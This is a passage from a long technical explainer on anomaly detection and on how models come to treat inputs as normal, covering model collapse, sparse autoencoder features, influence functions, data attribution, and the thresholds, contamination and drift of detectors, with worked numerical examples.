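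The outcome is much better if the engineer keeps the original readings and adds each new batch to them. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out both results, which other researchers had proved earlier. With n readings per batch, the average variance no longer falls to zero but settles at a fraction

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value. This is 98 per cent for batches of 100 and 84 per cent for batches of 10.

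Developers usually filter synthetic data before using them, and Qiao and colleagues prove that a biased filter can bring the collapse back. Their filter keeps the outputs closest to some ideal, and the variance then tends to zero even if all the earlier data remain. For example, if the engineer keeps only the half of each new batch closest to the average temperature, that half has only 14 per cent of the batch's variance. The variance of the training data falls to 14 per cent of the original in one round if this half replaces the old data, and in about ten rounds if it is added to them.

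A hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own few patients may unintentionally filter out realistic records of the kinds of patients it has never treated. Raters who favour typical text could similarly filter unusual text out of a chat model's training examples. The proofs don't predict how quickly a language model's output would become less varied, because they concern bell curves and because developers can add new human writing or filter for variety.

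An experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* shows that the variety of generated examples can affect models after a single round of training on them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics questions each, used another model to answer them, and trained three smaller models on the questions and answers. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8 per cent on three mathematics tests. Training on questions from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6 per cent, while training on questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1 per cent.

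## How can one find out what a model treats as normal, and why?

Zhang and colleagues trained models on two sets of mathematics questions and compared the results, which is a direct way to learn what a difference in the data does. Someone inspecting an existing model usually can't start with such an experiment, because they don't yet know which data to change. It takes less work to begin with the model's behaviour, then examine its internal numbers and its training data, and retrain only after identifying specific data that may be the cause.

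### Behaviour

The simplest test of a language model is to make the same request many times with very little instruction, as Hamilton and Mimno did with "Write a story". Every extra detail in a request changes which answers are likely, so a bare request comes closest to the model's defaults. The test needs many samples, because an answer that a model gives 1 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 300. An answer that never appears isn't necessarily missing from the model, since GPT-4o could state proportions that its samples failed to reproduce.

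A second test compares the scores of two inputs that differ in one attribute. For example, if "The surgeon washed her hands" has a surprisal 1.2 higher than the same sentence with "his", the version with "his" is 3.3 times as probable. Part of that gap may arise because "his" is more common in the training text. If changing "his" to "her" adds 0.5 in sentences about a person with no stated job, the word "surgeon" accounts for the other 0.7, or a factor of 2 in probability.

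Inspectors can test a detector by editing one entry in a record and checking how the score changes. But the edited record may describe something that couldn't exist. If someone changes a patient's age from 70 to 20 and leaves the retirement date in place, the score may rise because of the combination and not because of the age.

The other basic check is to take cases that people have verified as normal and work out the false-alarm rate for each subgroup. These estimates are very rough for small groups. One false alarm among 20 healthy cases is a rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. Subgroups also overlap. If most of the older patients in a hospital's records were scanned on the same machine, a high rate for older patients could be due to the scanner.

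### Breaking a representation into features

Behaviour can establish that a model treats two groups differently without revealing which of their properties it uses. For that, an inspector can look at the representation. The difference vectors that Lepori and colleagues used for possible and impossible events work only if someone has already chosen the categories to compare. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that rewrites a representation using a few features from a large set, looks for features without being told what they are. If x is the representation, the activation of feature i and the rebuilt representation are

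f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

The weights w_i determine what the feature responds to. Because ReLU removes negative values, b_i sets how strong the response must be before the feature becomes active. The direction d_i is what the feature adds to the rebuilt representation, and b is a constant. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. Suppose a concept contributes an amount a along a direction of length 1. A feature for it with activation f gives a loss of (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. If λ is 1, a concept of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.5, while a concept of strength 0.4 gets none, because representing it would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error.

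In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these features explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the representations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

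One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. Another came closer to representing what is abnormal. It became active when a variable name in a short program was misspelt as "rihgt", in three programming languages. It also responded to division by zero and other programming errors, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence.

To test whether the model used this feature, the researchers fixed its activation at chosen values. When they set it far above its usual range, the model wrote an invented error message after a correct program. When they made it strongly negative, the model gave the result a faulty program would have produced without its fault. This is much better evidence than the list of inputs that activate the feature, because it connects the feature to what the model writes.

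### Why common concepts get features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a test of which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features in a model. Those that did were mostly ones that occur often in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They gave the model a phrase naming each concept and took the five most active features. The model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

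Larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest autoencoder, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need an autoencoder with about a billion features in use.

The autoencoder has its own training data, so this result is not direct evidence that frequency in the model's training data determines what the model represents. In the example above, a feature for the concept of strength 3 reduces the loss by 6.25 each time the concept occurs. If the concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens, the average reduction is 0.00625 per token, and if it occurs once in a million, the reduction is a thousand times smaller. An autoencoder with a limited number of features will therefore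 use them for common concepts, even if the model represents common and rare ones equally well. The autoencoders in this study learned from text very similar to Sonnet's pre-training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency in Sonnet's data or in the autoencoders' data mattered.

At least some of the gaps are due to the autoencoder's limits. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A model can also identify something by combining broader features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. So a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

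Training autoencoders on the same model with different text could separate the two explanations. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that autoencoders trained on different data recovered some of the same features, as did autoencoders trained on different models, so those features can't be accidents of one collection of text. But the models in that work turn text into vectors for uses such as search, and the shared features may not include rare concepts.

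### How far to trust the labels

Retraining an autoencoder can also produce a somewhat different set of features. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should give more weight to consistency, scored how closely features from separate runs matched, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was about 0.80 on a language model with a well-chosen type of autoencoder, compared with 0.97 on artificial data designed to suit the method. Rarer features tended to be less consistent, so anyone studying rare cases should train several autoencoders before relying on a feature from any one of them.

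Feature names can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active. Templeton and colleagues also found that weak activations were less specific, though they point out that strong activations affect the model's output most. They had more trouble measuring the opposite error, where a feature stays inactive even though its concept is present. That error may matter more to someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm.

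### Features for known and unknown names

Some features distinguish the familiar from the unfamiliar, whatever the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used existing autoencoders to search for such features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each type of name, they scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did, and also the other way round. They then picked the features with the highest minimum score across the four types, which excluded any feature that worked only for films.

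In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the best features of this kind were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features also mostly gave the expected result on 283 songs released after the model's training cutoff.

The researchers then added a feature's direction d to the representation of the name:

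x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-name feature in this way made the chat version of the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature only slightly reduced refusals, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The experiment used ten randomly chosen features as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1, and the additions were large, at about twice the usual length of the whole representation. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the direction can control refusal than how much it does so in ordinary use.

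The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been taught to decline questions, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training used a distinction the model already had. They also found that the unknown-name direction affects the parts of the network that collect facts about a name and carry them to the end of the question. It made those parts take less information from the name.

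*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a replacement for part of the network out of 30 million features and drew graphs of how those features affect one another on a particular prompt. Because the graphs describe the replacement, the researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them on the original model. For example, when Haiku is given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt included an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

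The same research found a circuit that declines to answer by default. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude tends to decline unfamiliar questions unless "known entity" features override the refusal, which they sometimes do wrongly. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact the user asked for. The interventions in Gemma similarly suggest that recognising a name affects whether the model answers, but Gemma is a different model and had to learn to decline in post-training.

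Researchers can't count on getting a graph like this for every odd answer. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Neither study connects familiarity to the training data. Ferrando and colleagues used the model's answers to decide which names it knew, and did not count how often each name occurred in training. Frequent names are presumably more likely to be known, but a name could occur often in the training data with few facts about it, as the Karpathy example suggests.

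### Tokens that hardly ever occurred

Rarity can also leave a trace in a model's weights. A language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, sometimes using text other than the training data, so a string can get its own token but hardly appear in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting such under-trained tokens automatically. Its title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote about in a 2023 blog post.

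Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs. At other times the vector changes only through weight decay, a common rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If the learning rate is 0.0003 and the decay setting is 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps in which the token doesn't occur, the vector has about 5 per cent of its original length. Someone who has the weights but not the training text can therefore look for unusually short vectors to find tokens that may have been rare or absent in training.

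A short vector suggests that a token was rare in training, but doesn't prove it. Some developers exempt these vectors from weight decay, and some models use the same vectors for input and output, so training adjusts a token's vector even when the token is absent. Asking the model to repeat the token is a sensible check. A rare token needn't mean a rare subject, because the same name with different spacing or capital letters may use other tokens.

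### Searching the training data

If the training data are available, the most obvious step is to count how often a word or topic appears in them. In the lighthouse trace, for example, the favoured words became more common through the stages of OLMo's post-training. The counts depend on how the search is done. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, searched for each element's name with a space on either side, so their count for "lead" included the verb.

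Text matching searches the training data for passages that resemble a particular output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in the training text of OLMo models that match parts of an answer word for word. A match means that the model could have learned the wording from that passage, but it may have learned it elsewhere. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model could have learned the same thing from a paraphrase, which an exact search would miss.

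Looser matching can work well when the sources are distinct. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, trained language models on five collections of questions and answers, then tried to identify which collection each answer to a new question came from. A method that compares the longest sequence of words two texts share was right about 94 per cent of the time. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was right 58 per cent of the time with one of the models and was never right on a collection with very short multiple-choice answers.

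### Influence functions

Matching compares texts, while an influence function estimates how a training example changed the model. The target is the result of leaving one example out, training again, and measuring how the loss on some other input changes. Doing that for every example in a set of n would take n + 1 training runs. A method called TracIn estimates it from a single run, using saved copies of the weights:

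I(i → j) = Σ_t (η_t / |B_t|) ∇L(z_j, θ_t) · ∇L(z_i, θ_t)

Here z_i is the training example and z_j is the input whose treatment needs explaining. The gradient ∇L, taken at weights θ_t, lists how the loss on an example would change if each weight increased slightly. The product of the two gradients is positive when a weight change that helps the model fit z_i also helps it fit z_j. The learning rate η_t sets the size of the step, and |B_t| is the number of examples used in that step. The sum covers the training steps that used z_i.

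Suppose a model of the motors has a single weight, its estimate m of the average temperature, and the loss for a reading x is ½(x − m)². The gradient is m − x. When m is 60, a training reading of 70 has a gradient of −10 and a later reading of 72 has a gradient of −12. The product of the gradients is 120, so with a learning rate of 0.01 and one reading per step, the influence is 0.01 × 120, or 1.2. Training on the 70-degree reading moves m to 60.1 and reduces the loss on the 72-degree reading from 72 to 70.8, as predicted. For a later reading of 58, the influence is −0.2, because raising m makes the fit worse.

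Older influence functions use only the finished model. They put the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives between the two gradients, to account for how much a change in the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Calculating this matrix for a large network takes a great deal of computation, and several studies have found the estimates unreliable in deep networks.

Influence scores might help identify the training examples a model treats as unusual. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) tested four ways of using TracIn's influence scores to flag suspect examples. They used three image datasets and three tabular datasets, and planted wrong labels or anomalies in the training sets. The best signal was self-influence, the influence of an example on itself, which is large when fitting the example requires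 large changes to the weights. It worked well for labels changed at random, but did worse when few labels were wrong or when all the errors were in one class.

None of the four reliably found anomalies. In two of the three tables, self-influence scored close to zero at picking out examples of a class that the researchers had made rare. The exception was the table with only two classes. But self-influence measured in the first pass through the data alone found all the rare examples in one of the two difficult tables and did fairly well in the other. Adding up the influence over all of training had hidden these examples.

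The signals also failed on images from a different collection that the researchers had added to the training set under one of the existing labels. The networks learned to give these images that label with 100 per cent accuracy. The signals probably failed because the added images resembled one another closely enough to be easy to learn, and an example that a network fits well has a small gradient. Once a network has learned such images, it treats them as normal.

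The test has some limits. To save time, Myrtakis and colleagues calculated influence from the last layer only. They also set the cutoff using the number of planted errors, which a real inspector wouldn't know, so the results look somewhat better than they would in practice.

### Training a model to name its sources

Mo and colleagues developed DebugLM to avoid reconstructing the origin of an answer afterwards. They give each source of training data a tag. The model sees every example in its ordinary form, and also in a form that begins with a special trigger and ends with the source's tag. The training loss is

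L = L_standard + β L_debug

where the second term covers the tagged version and β sets its weight. A developer who later adds the trigger to a question gets an answer followed by a tag.

The percentages below are for correct sources with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Method | Average of five sources | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
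| BM25 | 58.0% | 15.2% |
| Longest shared sequence | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| Similarity of meaning | 90.9% | 61.0% |
| Separate classifier | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 84.8% |

The separate classifier was a small language model trained to sort texts by source. It had no access to the larger model's internals, yet it scored slightly higher. A high score on this test therefore doesn't establish that the tags identify what caused an answer, since recognising the subject or style is enough to score well.

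Mo and colleagues tested DebugLM with differently worded questions about the invented authors in one of the collections, and it named the right source every time. But those authors appear in no other collection, so DebugLM could have identified the source from their names alone. In a better test, they restricted answers to a single letter. The tags stayed accurate, while the methods that match outputs to training text failed. But DebugLM still receives the question, so a tag could reflect the question's subject.

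DebugLM can't be added to a finished model, and it isn't clear that the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. Training with tags may also change the model that the tags are meant to explain. The tagged Llama gave good answers 73 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a version trained the same way without tags.

### Changing the data

Fixing a feature's value can show that the feature affects the output, but not where the feature came from. Counts, matches and influence scores point to data that might be responsible, but rare data tend to be unusual in other ways too, which could also explain the behaviour. Testing whether particular data caused a behaviour requires removing them or adding more, retraining, and comparing the models.

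Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on certain training examples by removing them and retraining the model, and whether those examples are enough to produce the behaviour by adding them to the training data. Both tests need a control. For example, removing 10,000 examples also makes the training set smaller, so the resulting model should be compared with one trained after removing 10,000 examples at random. Training also involves chance, starting with the random initial weights, so a difference between two models means little unless it is larger than the differences among several models trained on the same data.

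Adding up the effects of removing examples one at a time can badly understate their combined effect. Suppose the engineer's one-peaked curve is based on 1,000 winter readings averaging 60 degrees and 1,000 summer readings averaging 70. Deleting one typical summer reading lowers the mean of 65 by 0.0025 degrees. Adding up the influence scores for all 1,000 summer readings would therefore give a drop of 2.5 degrees, but deleting them all lowers the mean by 5.

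Few people can afford to retrain a large language model several times. They can instead use a smaller model, which may behave differently, or train an existing model further on the suspected data. Further training measures a slightly different effect, since data can influence a model differently at the end of training than in the middle. Kamath and colleagues trained an existing model further on counting examples, and their modest result doesn't show what effect the same examples would have had earlier in training.

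### A detector that flags the night shift

Suppose a factory's detector turns five measurements and the time of day into eight internal numbers and scores each reading by its squared distance from the average of the training readings. In January, technicians check 10,000 readings and find every motor healthy. The detector flagged 80 of the 8,000 day-shift readings (1 per cent) and 240 of the 2,000 night-shift readings (12 per cent), a gap far too large to be chance.

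The engineer first changes only the recorded time of the night readings, from 2 a.m. to 2 p.m. The detector still flags 236. The factory turns the heating down at night, so she restores the original times and raises the recorded hall temperature from 5 degrees to the daytime 18. The detector now flags 60. Cold seems to matter more than the hour. However, the edited records combine night-time motor temperatures with a warm hall, which may never happen in practice.

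One of the eight internal numbers closely follows the hall temperature, and it accounts for most of the flagged readings' distance from the average. When she fixes that number at its training average, the number of flags falls to 55. So the detector uses it, but she still doesn't know why the detector puts cold readings so far from the average.

The training data contain 50,000 readings, of which only 1,000 come from the night shift, all from July. No reading from any shift has a hall temperature below 12 degrees. Either the shortage of night readings or the absence of cold ones could be responsible. She retrains the detector five times for each of several kinds of healthy reading, adding 5,000 readings of that kind each time. After each retraining, she resets the threshold so that the detector flags 1 per cent of healthy day-shift readings.

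| Readings added | Healthy January night readings flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Day shift, warm hall | 12% |
| Night shift, July | 11% |
| Day shift, heating off | 4% |
| Night shift, January | 1% |

Results for the same data vary by about one percentage point, so adding July nights made no clear difference, which suggests that a general shortage of night readings was not the problem. Adding cold daytime readings removed most of the false alarms. The rest disappeared only with readings from January nights, when the hall is cold and the motors also carry a lighter load. Before she installs the new detector, she still has to test it on motors that failed on cold nights, because a detector that accepts everything below 12 degrees would have produced the same results in the last row.

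## How can an anomaly detector's boundary be moved?

The easiest way to move a detector's boundary is to change its threshold. The factory engineer could have raised hers in a minute, which would have stopped many of the false alarms but also hidden some real faults. Instead, she waited for winter and fixed the detector by adding readings from cold January nights. Changing the training data, adding labelled anomalies or changing the representation takes more work, but can correct mistakes that changing the threshold can't.

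### Moving the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. Suppose a detector scores 100,000 motor readings, of which 100 come from faulty motors. Scores for healthy readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for faulty ones follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is 0.98, so the detector is very good at ranking faulty readings above healthy ones.

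| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 2,273 | 4% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 3 | 84% |

The best threshold depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. Of the three, 2 is best if a missed fault is as bad as 100 false alarms, and 3 is best if it is only as bad as ten.

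At a threshold of 2, the detector flags only 2.3 per cent of healthy readings, yet 96 per cent of its alarms are false. This is because healthy readings outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. If π is the share of cases that are anomalous (the base rate), R the share of anomalies that the detector catches and F the share of normal cases that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

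If one reading in ten were faulty, 80 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct at the same threshold. A detector can therefore look reliable on a test set full of anomalies and then raise many false alarms in a factory where faulty readings are rare.

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) describes a common way to set a threshold, which is to score a set of verified normal cases and pick the value that only the permitted share of them exceeds. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 normal cases, that is roughly the hundredth-highest score.

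This method controls F but not the share of alarms that are real, which also depends on π. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) compares a fixed threshold with one that adjusts to the alarms already raised. With the fixed threshold, the share of false alarms rose when anomalies were rare. The adjustable threshold kept that share within a set limit by becoming stricter. A stricter threshold on the same scores can't catch more anomalies, and usually catches fewer.

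No single threshold can correct a bad ranking, such as one that puts a rare group of healthy cases above the real faults.

### Changing the training mix

The night-shift detector made mistakes because its training data lacked one kind of healthy reading. Reis and colleagues propose preventing such gaps in driving data by having each vehicle select what to record as it drives. The vehicle would compare each scene with the dataset collected so far and favour scenes that would make the dataset more varied or better balanced.

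Training data can also include things that don't belong there. Contamination is the presence of unlabelled anomalies in data that people assume to be normal. If a share ε of the training examples are anomalies, a density model learns a blend of two distributions:

p_train(x) = (1 − ε) p⁺(x) + ε p⁻(x)

Here p⁺ is the density of normal cases and p⁻ that of anomalies. Suppose 95 per cent of the data are normal and spread evenly over a length of 100, while the other 5 per cent are anomalies spread evenly over a separate length of 1. The density of the data is then 0.95/100 = 0.0095 where the normal cases lie and 0.05/1 = 0.05 where the anomalies lie. A model that learns this mixture perfectly gives every anomaly a density about five times that of any normal case, and so ranks every anomaly as more normal. Its AUROC is 0, and more data from the same source would not help.

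The damage depends on both the number of anomalies and how concentrated they are. In this example, the ranking stays correct as long as anomalies make up less than 1 in 101 of the data. If the same 5 per cent were spread over a length of 50, their density would be 0.001 and the model would still rank them as the most unusual cases. Scattered anomalies therefore do less harm than a repeated fault, such as a misaligned machine scratching every part in the same place.

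A developer can try to remove suspected anomalies before training. In *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) note that existing methods of this kind need an estimate of ε, the share of anomalies in the training data, which people seldom know. The median share across 57 benchmark datasets was 5 per cent, but the people who built those datasets could count the labelled anomalies. Filtering can also remove legitimate rare cases, since these tend to look suspicious too.

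### Correcting a detector afterwards

Patra and Ben Taieb's own method leaves the trained detector alone and adjusts its scores with evidence from another source. If p_train(x) is the density from the contaminated model and T(x) is a number that is higher for inputs the evidence suggests are normal, the adjusted density is

p_new(x) ∝ p_train(x) × e^(T(x)/β)

A small β gives the evidence more weight. The formula has the same form as the one for post-training a chat model, with evidence in place of the reward. Many detectors produce only a normality score, and for those the method adds T(x)/β to it.

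In the example with lengths of 100 and 1, the density is 5.3 times as high among the anomalies as among the normal cases. With β set to 0.5, the evidence T has to be at least 0.83 (0.5 × ln 5.3) higher for normal cases than for anomalies to reverse the ranking. If T runs from 0 to 1, the evidence has to be very good to produce a gap that large.

For images, the evidence came from CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. The researchers wrote descriptions of normal and abnormal examples, such as "missing wire" for a cable, and T measured how much better the normal descriptions fitted a picture than the abnormal ones did. They then made a tenth of each training set anomalous and tested seven detectors. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. ViSA and RealIAD contain pictures of manufactured products, some with defects. The CIFAR-10 tests treated one kind of object as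 normal and the others as anomalies.

| Detector and images | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFLOW on ViSA | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| PatchCore on ViSA | 0.272 | 0.745 | 0.629 |
| RD on RealIAD | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
| RD on CIFAR-10 | 0.663 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

The combination beat both of its parts in the first row, but in the other rows it did worse than the better part, by a large margin for RealIAD. A version that chooses β automatically raised the RealIAD result only to 0.728. Without labelled anomalies, it's hard to tell in advance whether the combination will beat both parts.

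PatchCore's score of 0.272 is probably a result of how the test was designed. PatchCore stores features of its training images and rates how anomalous a new image is by its distance from them. For the product images, the test set included the same anomalies that had been added to the training set, so PatchCore had already stored features of many of the defects it was supposed to find.

Most detectors also improved when the training data were clean, so much of the gain seems to come from what CLIP and the written descriptions add rather than from undoing contamination. Poor evidence can make a detector much worse. On pendigits, a tabular dataset of handwritten digits, evidence with an AUROC of 0.47 lowered a detector's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.56.

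### Training on examples of the abnormal

Labelled anomalies can change how a model ranks inputs. In outlier exposure, a classifier trains on its usual labelled examples and also on a collection of outside examples, for which it learns to have no preference among its classes. The loss is

L = average of −ln p(correct class) over normal examples + α × average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k over outside examples

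where K is the number of classes, p_k is the probability of class k, and α sets the weight of the outside examples. With ten classes, the second average is lowest, at 2.3, when every class gets a probability of 0.1. If one class gets 0.98 and the others share the rest equally, it is 5.5. Training therefore pushes the classifier's confidence down on the outside examples, in the hope that it will also fall on other unfamiliar inputs.

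Li and colleagues tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a separate collection of images as the outside examples. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but it did not improve on handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the photographs in either collection.

Learning to be unsure about a wide range of images also made the network worse at recognising familiar objects under changed conditions. Its accuracy on these images fell by more than 10 per cent compared with ordinary training. These are cases of covariate shift, where people usually want the classifier to keep working.

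Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups. But it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was meant to recognise. The network had learned to put things like cups and skyscrapers in the extra class, which is a much narrower category than everything that isn't a keyboard or a porcupine.

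Ye and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2021. They compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on some labelled anomalies, using images of clothing, satellite data and records of misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. At the same false-alarm rate, the detectors trained with labelled anomalies caught more anomalies of some kinds and fewer of others.

Training a detector on labelled examples of one fault can make it worse at catching another. Suppose healthy motors vary independently in temperature and vibration. One fault raises temperature by three standard deviations on average, and another raises vibration by the same amount. A detector that adds the two measurements, with a threshold that flags 5 per cent of healthy motors, catches 68 per cent of each fault. Now suppose the only labelled faults are cases of overheating. Training on these makes the detector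 ignore vibration, which doesn't help to identify overheating. It now catches 91 per cent of overheating motors but only 5 per cent of those with the vibration fault, the same rate at which it flags healthy motors.

### Using a few faults to set the threshold

One way to avoid this bias is to keep the anomalies out of training and use them only to choose the threshold. In *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated aircraft engines that run until they fail. They trained a model on readings from well before failure and then froze it. When they had no examples of faults, they set the threshold so that 95 per cent of separate healthy readings fell below it. Otherwise, they chose the threshold that best separated the faults from the healthy readings.

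The table shows results for the most complex set of engines, which has six operating conditions and two types of fault. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of faulty readings that the detector catches.

| Faulty readings used | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.437 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.425 | 0.975 |
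| 4 | 0.996 | 0.687 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.995 | 0.673 | 0.998 |
| All available | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.998 |

Using a handful of faults gave much lower recall than using none. Suppose healthy readings score up to 5 and the one known fault scores 40. Every threshold between 5 and 40 separates them, so the fault gives no reason to prefer 6 to 39. But a threshold of 39 would miss a milder fault that scores 20. Nie and colleagues say a tiny set of faults can be biased towards one engine or one stage of wear.

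Something besides the threshold also changed in this comparison, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold but differs between rows. Using all the faults also produced more correct alarms and fewer false ones than using none, which moving a threshold can't do. The AUROCs match those that the paper reports elsewhere for different versions of the score, so the rows may have used different versions. The last two rows have the same AUROC, so they best show the effect of the threshold alone. Between them, recall rose from 0.673 to 0.977 while precision fell from 0.995 to 0.961.

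A much simpler detector, which measures the distance to the most similar healthy readings, did almost as well as the new model on these engines, with an AUROC of 0.996. On another of the four sets it did better, scoring 0.991 against the new model's 0.965. All the results come from one simulator.

### Changing what the model measures

For the same engines, much can depend on what a model computes from its data. Nie and colleagues' score has three parts: the model's error in predicting the next reading from earlier ones, its error in predicting each sensor from the other sensors given the operating condition, and the distance between its representation of a reading and the average for healthy readings.

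On the most complex engines, the part of the detector that predicted the next reading had an AUROC of 0.513 by itself, and the part that measured distance from the average had 0.498. The part that predicted each sensor from the others had 0.998. All three used the same healthy training data, so changing what the detector measured raised its AUROC from about chance to nearly perfect.

In another test, the researchers took a healthy reading and replaced some of its sensor values with those from another healthy reading. The full score passed the threshold 9 per cent of the time when both readings came from the same operating condition, and every time when they came from different conditions. Each value was normal by itself, but a healthy engine doesn't produce that combination.

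The choice of training task can move the boundary a lot, but healthy data don't show which task to choose. The researchers could see that relations between sensors mattered most because they had labelled faults to test on. Predicting the next reading could have worked better for a different fault, such as one that made all the readings change too quickly but kept them consistent with one another.

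### Updating as the world changes

A detector's boundary can become wrong when operating conditions change, even if nobody moves it. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) describes how a detector fitted to one set of conditions can raise persistent false alarms after such a change. It recommends a separate test for these changes, which would suspend anomaly decisions, and so leave the machine without a working detector, until the detector has retrained on the new conditions.

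Detectors that learn continuously have a milder version of this problem. The detector in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) gives high anomaly scores to a new normal pattern until it has processed enough examples to treat the pattern as normal. Waiting briefly before reporting an anomaly reduces these false alarms but also delays warnings about real anomalies.

Updating a detector can help it cope with slow, harmless changes. Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots*, tested a small robot that hangs from four cables, using a fan to imitate gusts of wind. Their detector used only the forces in the motors, which drifted over several hours as conditions such as temperature changed. It learned from a few seconds of calm at the start, then updated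 itself using periods it had classified as free of anomalies. Over 14 sessions, it detected every gust and correctly accepted an average of 95.4 per cent of calm periods. Drift disrupted it less than it disrupted a version without updates.

That method works because the harmless changes were slow and the gusts were sudden. A slow fault can pass as a harmless change, and a detector that updates on every measurement can absorb even a sudden fault if it lasts. Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, measured this in simulations of receivers that listen for unauthorised radio transmitters. Each receiver keeps an estimate θ of the normal background power and updates it with every new measurement x. Leaving out what receivers share with one another, the rule is

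θ_new = θ + 0.015 (x − θ)

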